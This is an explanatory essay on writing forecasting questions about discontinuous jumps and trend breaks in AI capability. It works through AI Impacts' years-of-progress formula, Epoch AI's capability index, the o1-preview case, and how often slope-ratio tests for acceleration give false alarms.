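# Defining a discontinuous jump in AI capability for forecasting questions

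## What a question about a jump has to specify

A discontinuous jump in AI capability is an advance that takes AI systems well beyond the level expected from their earlier rate of progress. Researchers use the idea when they ask whether very powerful AI will arrive after years of visible approach or with little warning, and forecasters turn it into questions with a deadline. Such questions are hard to write because AI has improved quickly for years, so an impressive result may just continue the trend. Words such as "breakthrough" or "significant" don't specify when fast progress becomes a jump.

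The choice of definition can change forecasts by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, discuss a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines, was 2116. Even within one definition, the way a question was framed could shift answers by 10 to 15 years. Better definitions would not remove all the disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

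### Questions, scores and prices

A forecasting question consists of a question about the future and its resolution criteria, the written rules that determine which events make it resolve YES, NO or to a number. The resolver is the person, panel, platform or voting system that applies those rules. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probabilities into a community forecast, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question. It prefers to ask for the country's score in the 2050 edition of a named report on political freedom. Readers of a good question should be able to agree, before and after the event, on whether an outcome meets its terms.

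Once a question resolves, Metaculus scores each forecast with a logarithmic rule, ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a version rescaled so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100, which for a YES/NO question is 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*). A forecaster who answers 80% gets +68 points if the answer is YES and −132 if it is NO. If she believes 80%, she can expect 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or about 28 points; claiming 90% would cut her expected score to 21. Statisticians call a rule "proper" when, as here, reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score.

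On a prediction market, people instead trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Kalshi and Polymarket, which The Information calls the two biggest, use real money, while Manifold uses play money. Traders and journalists commonly read a price of 62 cents as a probability of 62%, and *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) shows when that reading is correct. Suppose a trader with wealth *y* gives the event probability *q* when the price is π. If she maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth, she buys *y*(*q* − π)/(π(1 − π)) contracts, or sells if that number is negative. Her demand rises linearly with her belief, so buying and selling balance where the price equals the average belief, provided that wealth and belief are unrelated. If they are related, the price moves towards the beliefs of richer traders.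 Other attitudes to risk also move the price away from the average belief, usually by little between 20 and 80 cents and by more near the extremes.

Even if a price reflects traders' average belief, that belief may be inaccurate. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket with what later happened, and found that prices on political questions were too close to 50%. On Kalshi, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before resolution corresponded to a probability of roughly 83%. AI is not one of the six subject categories in the Kalshi data. A contract on a rare jump will often have a low price, and low prices are the hardest to interpret. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) found that Polymarket purchases below 10 cents lost about 19% of the money spent, with a margin of error that includes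 zero. When related contracts were grouped by event and each event was given equal weight, the same purchases gained about 4%. The results for technology contracts also depended on the weighting. A price of 5 cents on an AI jump therefore shows that traders think it unlikely, but does not establish that its probability is 5%.

### Agreement on the facts, disagreement on the answer

Suppose a forecasting question reads, "Will there be a significant development in AI this year?" During the year, the best score on a respected mathematics test rises from 50% to 70%, after rising from 10% to 30% and then to 50% in the previous two years. In December, a company announces a model that does even better and postpones its release to February.

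Three readers could agree on all the facts about the year and still answer the question differently. One answers YES, because 20 points is a large gain and the new systems solve problems that no system could solve in January. Another answers NO, because progress was the same as in the previous two years. A third thinks that the answer depends entirely on the December model, and that an announcement without a release should not count.

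One of them then scores poorly because of how they read the question. If the first two had foreseen all of this and forecast 95% and 5%, a YES would give them +93 and −332 points. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract because, when two careful people reasonably understand the text differently, one of them is likely to get a poor score through no fault of their own. Averaging their forecasts would also be misleading, since 50% would look like deep uncertainty about AI when both forecasters were nearly sure what would happen.

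Published questions do use words of this kind. In *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, Anthony asked Metaculus users about "significant progress" on a test of whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Seventy-two people made forecasts, the community forecast was 33%, and Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous. The word "significant" may not have been the reason, because until April 2023 Metaculus had only that one label for questions it could not otherwise settle, whether the wording or the facts were unclear. Technical words can also be ambiguous. A Metaculus question about when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition" failed because researchers define ignition in different ways.

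Manifold's traders have met the same difficulty. The editor of the description for *Major physics discovery thanks to AI by the end of 2025?* reports in the comments changing "Never have occurred" to "Never have occurred on this timescale". Another Manifold market, *Will an AI make a new breakthrough on the hardest math problems*, avoids disputes over the word "breakthrough" by using a published list. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, sorts a set of unsolved mathematical problems into four levels of difficulty and labels the top level "Breakthrough". The market resolves YES if an AI solves one of those before any human does. Traders may disagree with how Epoch AI applies the label, but they can look up which problems have it.

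### Three meanings of "discontinuous"

People use "discontinuous" for different patterns, though it sounds more exact than "significant". A jump is a one-off gain well above the baseline trend, the line or curve of past progress to which a new result is compared. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress. Observers who look only at how much has changed may also call very fast but continuous progress discontinuous. The table gives invented yearly scores for each pattern, on a scale with no upper limit, with steady progress for comparison.

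| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Jump | 10 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Trend break | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 110 |
| Continuous but very fast | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |

In the jump series, the score in year 3 was 70, compared with 40 on the earlier trend. The extra 30 points equal three years of progress at the old rate, which then resumes. In the trend-break series, the score gains 10 points a year up to year 2 and 20 points a year from then on, so the slope ratio (the later rate divided by the earlier one) is 2. No single year stands out in this series. Year 3 is only 10 points above the old trend, but the gap keeps widening, and by year 5 both series stand at 90. A resolver who has only the year-5 score cannot distinguish a jump from a trend break, and so also needs the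 scores for the years in between.

The last series doubles every year. Its gain of 160 points in year 6 is far larger than any gain in the other rows, but it fits the series' earlier trend exactly. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the scores for years 1 and 2 would expect 60 in year 6, see 320, and report an enormous jump that came entirely from the choice of a straight line.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a way to draw this distinction for the whole economy. According to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, he would call the transition to advanced AI a "slow takeoff" if world output doubles within a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If output doubles in 16 years, then in 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, it passes this test, even though it ends up growing faster than anyone alive has seen. A jump straight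 from a 16-year doubling to a one-year doubling fails. "Slow" refers to how gradually growth speeds up, and the final growth rate can be the same in both cases.

*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares fast but continuous AI progress to Mount Everest, whose face is steep even though every point on it is close in height to the points beside it. The essay discusses a model by Tom Davidson, who predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Progress that fast doesn't require a jump. The distinction matters for preparation because a jump can come without warning, while steep continuous growth gives warning but little time to act on it.

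### The five parts of a definition

Manifold's *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?* copies a question that Metaculus users have forecast. The question defines a discontinuity as an advance that raises some progress metric "substantially above what would be expected based on extrapolating past progress". This wording describes a jump rather than very fast growth, but it is not enough to settle a bet. An operational definition also has to specify the metric, the baseline trend to extrapolate, how far above that trend counts as substantial, the time window, and who decides the outcome.

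The measure is the number that has to jump. It usually comes from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Each model gets a score, such as the percentage correct. Percentages stop at 100, so a score that starts at 95% has almost no room to jump. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one answer to this problem. Epoch AI statistically combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model, which puts models on a common scale even if they were evaluated on different benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

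A time horizon measures a model's capability by how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, regardless of how long the model itself works. The research organisation METR publishes the best-known series of time horizons.

For the baseline trend, the criteria have to specify which earlier results count, over what period, and what shape of curve is fitted to them. The doubling series above shows how much the shape matters. The choice of models also matters, because a line through the frontier models, those that held the best score when they were released, lies above a line through every model on the market. Fixing the line before the new result arrives is safer, because a curve fitted afterwards is pulled towards the result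 it is meant to test.

Size is the distance from the trend that counts as a jump, in points or in years of earlier progress. It has to exceed the ordinary scatter of results. If new models routinely land 8 points above or below the line, a 10-point threshold will mostly catch noise. The market *AI capability growth this year?*, shown on the trading site Solflare, has thresholds of 1500, 1550 and 1600 points on a public leaderboard, to be reached before 2027. Traders at one time put their chances at 99%, 79% and 43%. Steady progress can reach such levels, so they would test for a jump only if the criteria also stated where the trend was heading.

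The window sets the dates and must specify whether they apply to a model's announcement, its release, or the publication of its score. In the invented example, that choice determines which side of 31 December the postponed model falls on. The window's length also matters because over several years even a modest trend break moves far enough from the old trend line to pass for a jump, as the two series that meet at 90 show.

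The question also has to specify who resolves it, because that can change what is being forecast. The Information reported an 11% to 15% chance on Kalshi and Polymarket that OpenAI would announce in the following year that it had developed artificial general intelligence, or AI as smart as a person. OpenAI could decide the outcome of such a contract by choosing whether to issue a press release. The resolver also needs a way to reach NO. Metaculus warns that if a question can realistically end only in YES or in annulment (cancellation without a score), experienced forecasters will learn to lean towards YES. So for a question about a jump, someone has to publish the score and compare it with the trend even in a year when nothing remarkable happens.

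## Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity in almost the same words as the definition Metaculus users have forecast on. AI Impacts also measures how far above the trend an advance lies, by counting the years of progress at the past rate that would have produced the same improvement. This lets researchers compare advances in fields with no common unit of quality, such as warships and chess programs, because a record in either can be described as, for example, twenty years early.

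### The calculation

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as it stood in December 2019. A researcher picks a measure with a history, such as the pounds of cotton one worker can clean in a day. For each new record, she decides what the earlier trend was. AI Impacts assumes a linear or exponential trend unless the data clearly follow another curve, leaning towards exponential in doubtful cases. She calculates the past rate as the average between the first and last points of her chosen period, rather than from a line of best fit. She then divides the new gain by this rate and subtracts the time since the previous record.

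For a linear trend, the size of the jump in years is

*J* = (*x*₂ − *x*₁)/*r* − (*t*₂ − *t*₁), where *r* = (*x*₁ − *x*₀)/(*t*₁ − *t*₀).

The new record is *x*₂, set at time *t*₂, and the previous record is *x*₁, set at time *t*₁. The chosen trend starts from the value *x*₀ at time *t*₀. For an exponential trend, each value is replaced by its logarithm.

AI Impacts gives the example of a technology that has improved by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new development takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. The size of the jump also depends on the curve fitted to past progress. If the technology had taken fifty years to climb from 500 to 600 units, an exponential baseline would give a jump of 74 years.

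Because of the subtraction, progress that only returns a measure to its earlier trend does not count toward *J*. If a measure does not improve for a century and then improves by a century's worth of progress at once, *J* is zero.

A trend break barely registers on this measure either. AI Impacts switches to a faster trend only after two surprising results in a row, and starts the new trend at the third point. In the invented trend-break series from the previous section, which ran 10, 20, 30 and then 50, 70, 90, the score of 50 is a one-year jump at the old rate of 10 points a year. The average rate then rises to 13.3 points a year, so the score of 70 is a jump of only half a year. At the third fast point, the baseline becomes 20 points a year and the jump is zero, although progress is still twice as fast as before.

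AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives a real example of this in land speed records. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the yearly gain rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour. Against one linear trend through all the records, no car was at least ten years early. When the researchers split the records into several linear trends, four cars were 12 to 25 years early.

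The formula also needs a past rate of progress above zero. AI Impacts mentions a brand of scooter that went from zero scooters to one on the first day of production. By the formula, that is infinitely many years of progress, so AI Impacts sets such cases aside. An AI benchmark on which every earlier model scored zero would have the same problem.

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and a longer one "large". Size alone can mislead when the data are sparse or erratic, because any trend line is a guess and the next point will often miss it. A researcher therefore also judges, without a formula, whether each jump clearly departs from a well-established trend, and labels it "robust" if it does. A forecasting question about robust jumps would need to specify who makes that judgement.

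### What the historical search found

AI Impacts studied 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to book production. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least a century. The researchers counted 88 jumps of ten years or more and judged 20 of them robust. Ten events produced robust jumps of more than a century. The table shows how widely the results varied.

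| Development | Measure | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 years |
| Eli Whitney's cotton gin, 1793 | Cotton cleaned per person per day | 10 to 25 years |
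| Penicillin | Deaths from syphilis in the United States | None of ten years |
| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Rating of the best program | None of ten years |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Share of images labelled wrongly | None of ten years |

The last two rows are the AI cases. The 2007 jump in chess that AI Impacts identifies was worth a bit over five years of earlier progress. AlexNet, a neural network that entered the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of the trend, even though many researchers date the rise of modern AI from it. However, AI Impacts had only two earlier years of contest results to estimate that trend.

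The "20 of 38" figure is not the chance that a technology will jump, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. They received around ninety suggestions, took up those for which they could find data, and then chose measures that the suspected jump was likely to have affected. To estimate the base rate, which is the share of all trends that contain a jump, they would have had to choose trends without regard to how abrupt they looked. AI Impacts therefore calls its figures a loose upper bound, though the researchers studied some trends over limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

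When AI Impacts had verified only around five jumps of more than ten years, it called the base rate for all technologies "extremely low". The finished list is much longer, but it cannot show that the base rate is higher, because a determined search will find many examples even of something rare.

The starting probability for a one-year question depends heavily on whether past jumps are counted per year or per data point. Robust jumps of a century or more occurred in 32% of the 38 trends, but some of those trends cover thousands of years. The average trend had a 0.1% chance of such a jump per year and a 1.4% chance per new data point. These rates are compatible for slow-moving technologies, but AI produces data points quickly. Epoch AI counts 17 models that took first place on the ECI between February 2024 and June 2026, or about seven a year. The chance of a jump on the ECI within a year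 is therefore 0.1% using the yearly rate and about 10% using the rate per data point. The historical record gives no reason to prefer either rate.

### Four hundred years or eleven

The size of a jump in years can depend heavily on the curve fitted to earlier progress, as it does for the *Great Eastern*, a British passenger steamship of 1858. AI Impacts had no long series for ships in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in. This was reasonable because three years earlier the largest ship in the world had been only about 4% bigger than the Navy's largest. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in both weight and carrying capacity.

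Warships, however, had been growing faster than exponentially, and a hyperbola fits their history better. The hyperbola has the form *a*/(*T* − *t*), so it climbs ever more steeply and reaches infinity at a fixed date *T*. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve, depending on the measure. Even a much larger ship could not have been much further ahead, because the fitted curve reached infinity roughly a dozen years after the *Great Eastern*. Across the two measures, warships made 17 jumps of ten years or more against linear or exponential trends, but none against the hyperbola.

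The choice of curve changes only the claim about what people should have expected in 1858. By then the hyperbola was about to reach ships of infinite size, so a curve can fit the past well without being a sensible forecast. Even if a question about AI fixes its curve in advance, another reasonable choice might have given a very different answer.

### o1-preview: twenty months or two

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, its ECI is 135.8. The previous record was 130.0, set by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 20 June 2024.

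The trend used here to apply AI Impacts' method starts with GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023 and which has an ECI of 126.2. The record rose by 3.8 points in the 1.27 years from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 3.0 points a year. The 5.8 points that o1-preview added equal about 23 months of progress at that rate. Subtracting the nearly 3 months that had passed since the previous record leaves a jump of about 20 months.

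Other baselines make the jump smaller. Epoch AI puts the pace of non-reasoning models at 6 points a year, which makes the jump about 9 months. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, its analysis of scores going back to December 2021, gives about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The table applies the formula to each of these rates, and to the rate of a trend that starts with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024.

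| Baseline | Points a year | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Average from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 20 months |
| Epoch AI, non-reasoning models | 6 | 9 months |
| Epoch AI, before April 2024 | 8 | 6 months |
| Average from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, after April 2024 | 15 | 2 months |

AI Impacts' rules could justify either 20 months or 3 months. In the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the record rose by only 0.3 points. Three new records then added 3.5 points in less than four months. Under the third-point rule, a researcher could have recognised a faster trend before o1-preview. She could also have dismissed those steps, each about one point, as noise and kept the longer average. The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* supports the earlier date, since its fitted lines place the start of faster progress around February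 or March 2024, months before o1-preview.

The 9-month figure depends on hindsight, because Epoch AI fitted its line for non-reasoning models to releases up to February 2025, five months after o1-preview. A resolver in September 2024 could not have used that line. The jump is also smaller, about 6 months, if the resolver measures from the line instead of from the last record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about a point below the line, so part of o1-preview's gain only made up that shortfall.

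Uncertainty in the scores adds to the spread. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If the true score were at the bottom of that range, earlier progress would have been faster and the jump would shrink from 20 months to 7. If it were at the top, the record would not have risen between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the jump would be undefined. When earlier progress is slow, small errors in the scores can change the result a lot, because the formula divides by the rate of that progress.

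Epoch AI also estimated the likely score of the next non-reasoning model. Its 90% range for mid-September 2024 runs from about 127 to 138, which includes o1-preview's 135.8, so it is hard to call the jump robust on those figures. The case for a break in the trend is stronger across the many reasoning models that followed, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures. That is evidence of a lasting change in the rate of progress, but it does not establish how far ahead of the earlier trend the first reasoning model was.

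Anyone writing a question about this jump would also have to specify which model counts. OpenAI released a second reasoning model, o1-mini, on the same day, and its ECI of 136.6 is higher, so strictly o1-preview never held the record. With o1-mini as the new record, the jump is 24 months at the slowest rate in the table and between 10 and 11 months at Epoch AI's rate of 6 points a year. The ranking could also change, because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks and models. For example, it gave Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, a score of 161.0 in one edition and 162.5 in a later one.

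### Why ten years is the wrong threshold

AI Impacts chose its ten-year threshold for technologies with long histories. The public ECI covers only models released since January 2023, and its scores have risen quickly. Even at the slow early rate of 3 points a year, a ten-year jump in September 2024 would have required an ECI of about 161. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was the first model to reach that score, in April 2026. A one-day jump equal to all the progress of the eighteen months after September 2024 would therefore have missed the threshold.

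At the more recent pace of 14 points a year, which Epoch AI reports for the period since September 2024, a ten-year jump would take more than 140 points. Claude Fable 5 scores 162, only 108 points above one of the weakest models in the table, a small chatbot from April 2023 that scores 54. A question with a ten-year threshold would therefore almost certainly resolve NO, even after an advance that everyone would describe as a sudden leap.

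On a percentage benchmark, the threshold can be impossible to reach. If the best score has been rising by 20 points a year, even a jump from 0% to 100% equals only five years of earlier progress.

A threshold in months is more useful, but there is little room between one that measurement error could cross and one that no model has come near. If the baseline is 14 points a year and a new record arrives after seven weeks, the median time that a model has held first place, a one-year jump would require a gain of about 16 points and a six-month jump about 9. The largest gain by a new record-holder since GPT-4, in Epoch AI's data to 1 September 2026, is o1-mini's 6.6 points. A three-month jump would require about 5 points, which is roughly the width of Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single recent model, so measurement error could decide the outcome.

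The number of points in a month of progress also changes with the trend. A gain of 6 points equals two years of progress at the pace of 2023 and early 2024, but only about five months at 14 points a year. If AI progress keeps speeding up, the same gain will count as a smaller and smaller jump. That makes sense if the question is whether an advance should have surprised people who knew the latest trend, but a fixed number of points is a better threshold if the question is whether a large absolute change took place.

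### Jumps that money can buy

A developer can also set a record early by spending far more than anyone has before. Suppose a score rises by 5 points with every doubling of the money spent on training, and the largest training budget normally doubles every year. One year after the last record, a developer spends 16 times as much. The gain per doubling is still 5 points, but the score rises by 20 points, which is four years of progress in one year and therefore a three-year jump.

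Researchers disagree about whether such a case should count. Some would exclude it because the break is in the budget and not in the technology. A forecaster can study budgets separately, and may conclude that nobody could raise enough money to cause a large enough break. A burst of spending is also hard to repeat, so it is weak evidence about the pace of later progress. Others answer that a system's abilities have the same consequences whatever it cost to build. They would ask whether any strategically important ability arrived early, even if the overall score stayed on its usual curve.

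AI Impacts' formula has no term for cost, so jumps bought with extra spending count in full. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years before its owners sold it, but it still counts as a jump of 400 years. Including bought jumps seems the better default for a question about capability, such as how soon a powerful system might exist, because they surprise the people who have to prepare as much as other jumps do. Excluding them makes sense when the question is whether researchers have found a better method.

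The distinction is hard to apply to o1-preview. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that OpenAI used less than 20% more computation to train such models than to train the ordinary models they were built on. GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed roughly nine times its original training computation to match the full o1 model on a test of PhD-level science questions. On this evidence, the gain came from a new method rather than more training computation.

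But reasoning models also use more computation each time they answer. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as much text with extended reasoning switched on. It estimates that about half of that model's improvement came from the new training and half from the longer reasoning. A rule that excludes jumps that come from using more computation would therefore have to say whether it covers computation used in training, in answering, or both. Epoch AI describes all these estimates as highly uncertain. It made them about a year after o1-preview came out, so a resolver with a deadline at the end of 2024 could not have used them.

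A resolver who had to subtract the effect of spending would be guessing for later models too, because developers often keep their training budgets secret. Epoch AI's table of models has no figure for the training computation of GPT-5.5 Pro and marks its estimate for GPT-5 as "Speculative".

The asker can deal with cost more reliably through the choice of measure. AI Impacts found its jump of about 7,000 years for nuclear weapons by measuring the energy released per weight of explosive. When it measured energy per dollar, it found no clear progress, though it calls that evidence weak. In an AI question, the asker can make this choice explicit by specifying either the best score at any price or the best score below a stated cost per task.

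## Testing whether the rate of progress has changed

Counting years of earlier progress works for measuring jumps but barely detects a trend break. Testing whether AI now improves faster means comparing the rate of progress in two periods. This requires scores on one scale over several years, a date that divides the periods, and a way to tell a real change from noise. Researchers have made these choices differently, and their estimates of the 2024 speed-up range from 1.4 to 2.3 times the earlier rate.

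### One scale for models and benchmarks

A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show two trends. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks with the method that also underlies the ECI. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)).

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0% and 100%. If capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope α, which is higher when its tasks are more similar in difficulty. A model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73% if α is 1 and 95% if α is 3. The second score is higher because a model that can do one of many similarly difficult tasks can do most of them.

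Researchers observe only the scores, so they have to estimate *C*, *D* and α. Ho and colleagues searched for the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link their benchmarks. The formula contains no dates, so any trend over time has to come from the scores.

The predictions stay the same if every *C* and *D* rises by the same amount, or if every *C* and *D* doubles while every α halves. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. Epoch AI places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the ECI, so one unit on the original scale corresponds to roughly 24 ECI points.

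A single index can miss differences in progress between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A sudden gain in one skill may therefore barely move the index, so a question about that skill needs a narrower measure.

### The two-line test

To test whether the rate of progress has changed, Ho and colleagues keep only the frontier models and fit two straight lines to their capabilities over time. The fit also estimates the date of the breakpoint between them. They divide the later slope by the earlier one and declare an acceleration if the ratio passes a threshold, which they set at 2 for the real data.

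This two-line test is meant for trend breaks and can misclassify the other patterns. For example, the invented jump series from the first section runs 10, 20, 30 and then 70, 80, 90, 100. If the two lines have to meet at the breakpoint, the best fit rises by 19 points a year until year 4 and by 10 afterwards, so a sudden gain looks like a slowdown. If the lines need not meet, both have a slope of 10 and the gap between them shows the jump. The series that doubles every year would easily test positive for a trend break, although it never leaves its trend. Resolution criteria that rely on two lines should state whether the lines must meet and whether steady progress forms a straight line on the chosen scale.

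Ho and colleagues tried the test on simulated models whose capability rose steadily and then, from a set date, rose two, four or eight times as fast. They added random noise, turned the capabilities into benchmark scores, and ran the test on those scores. With moderate noise, and with all models speeding up, the test detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months.

Noise had the largest effect on this delay. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. The size of the acceleration made little difference. Detection may take longer with real data than in these simulations, because record-holding models have arrived about seven weeks apart in recent ECI data. Three months after an acceleration, only about two new records would reflect it.

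The test also found an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that had none, which is more worrying for a question writer. The rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. A likely reason is that the procedure searches for the best place to bend the line, and a few scores that are high by chance can create an apparent bend.

### What false alarms do to a question

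Suppose a question asks whether this test will show an acceleration by 31 December. A forecaster gives a 10% chance that the pace of progress doubles in time, and assumes the test would detect a real doubling 90% of the time. The probability of a YES from a real doubling is then 0.10 × 0.90, or 9%, while the probability of a YES from a false alarm, at the test's 38% false-alarm rate, is 0.90 × 0.38, or about 34%.

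She should therefore forecast 43%, more than four times her probability that the pace of AI progress doubles. If the question resolves YES, there is a 21% chance (0.09/0.432) that the pace really doubled and a 79% chance that the result is a false alarm. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the range that Ho and colleagues report, and for a stricter test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

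| False-alarm rate | Chance of YES | Chance of a real doubling after a YES |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 67% |
| 14% | 22% | 42% |
| 38% | 43% | 21% |
| 54% | 58% | 16% |

A market price of 43 cents on this question could accurately reflect the chance of a YES resolution and still mislead a journalist who reads it as the chance of an acceleration. A NO resolution would be more informative. At a false-alarm rate of 38%, it would cut the forecaster's probability of a real doubling from 10% to under 2%.

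If the resolver runs the test every month and a single alarm is enough for YES, the chance of a false alarm rises with each run. Two independent runs, each with a 38% false alarm rate, would give at least one false alarm 62% of the time. Monthly runs share most of their data, so the increase would be smaller, but the criteria should still fix one date for the test. Ho and colleagues call their detection method "ad hoc" and recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. Anthropic has since used a slope ratio of this kind to assess its own models.

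### The break of April 2024

On the real data, the best breakpoint was April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units (roughly 8 ECI points) a year before that date and by 0.689 units (roughly 16 ECI points) a year afterwards. Ho and colleagues report a ratio of 1.95, so a question with a threshold of 2 would have resolved NO.

The later slope fell short of the threshold by only about a third of an ECI point a year. A slope of 0.704 would have reached it. The uncertainty is much larger. When Ho and colleagues fitted one line to the whole frontier, the slope was 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. A few revised benchmark scores could have changed the answer from NO to YES.

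The most popular explanation among researchers is that reasoning models caused the speed-up, but the first of these models came out five months after the estimated break. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that several models without built-in reasoning already lie on the faster trend line. A question about whether a particular invention caused a trend break would need evidence beyond the date.

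Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also dates the break to April 2024 and estimates the acceleration at 90%. But Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis estimates that reasoning models gain 14 points a year and non-reasoning models gain 6, a ratio of 2.3. By that calculation, the threshold question resolves YES.

Part of the difference comes from how the analyses divide the models. Ho and colleagues split them by date, so every record after April 2024 belongs to the faster period. Epoch AI splits them into reasoning and non-reasoning models, and its non-reasoning line continues to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, overlapping with the reasoning line for five months. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out between April and September 2024, therefore count towards the faster trend in Ho and colleagues' analysis and the slower trend in Epoch AI's.

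The choice of starting date matters even more. The analysis of September 2026 starts its slower line with GPT-4 in March 2023, whereas Epoch AI's earlier analysis goes back to December 2021. In the older scores, the record rose from 109 for Google's GLaM in December 2021 to about 126 for GPT-4, or roughly 13 points a year, which is close to the recent pace. Then the record hardly moved for a year. Including the earlier rise increases the old rate, so the later acceleration looks smaller. Progress may also have been unusually slow in 2023, in which case part of the speed-up was a return to normal. The evidence for this is weak, because the 90% interval for GLaM runs from 89 to 116, and Epoch AI advises caution with any score from before 2023.

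The last row of the table combines a start in March 2023 with a split at April 2024. It uses the average rate between the first and last records of each period in Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

| Slower period or group | Faster period or group | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024, Ho and colleagues | After April 2024 | 1.95 |
| December 2021 to April 2024, Epoch AI | After April 2024 | 1.9 |
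| Non-reasoning models from March 2023, Epoch AI | Reasoning models from September 2024 | 2.3 |
| March 2023 to April 2024 | April 2024 to June 2026 | 12 |

The ratio of 12 is unreliable because the earlier rate is close to zero. The earlier period contains only three record-holders, whose scores differ by less than two points. A question that fixed both dates but set no minimum number of models would still produce this ratio.

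*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, by Epoch AI, compares eight kinds of curve instead of using the slope ratio. The curves include a single straight line, two separate lines, an exponential and a hyperbola. Epoch AI repeatedly hid the later data, fitted each curve to the rest, and measured how well it predicted the next six months. This guards against choosing a flexible curve that only fits past noise.

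Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best across the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. A smooth curve also has no breakpoint on which to base a forecasting question.

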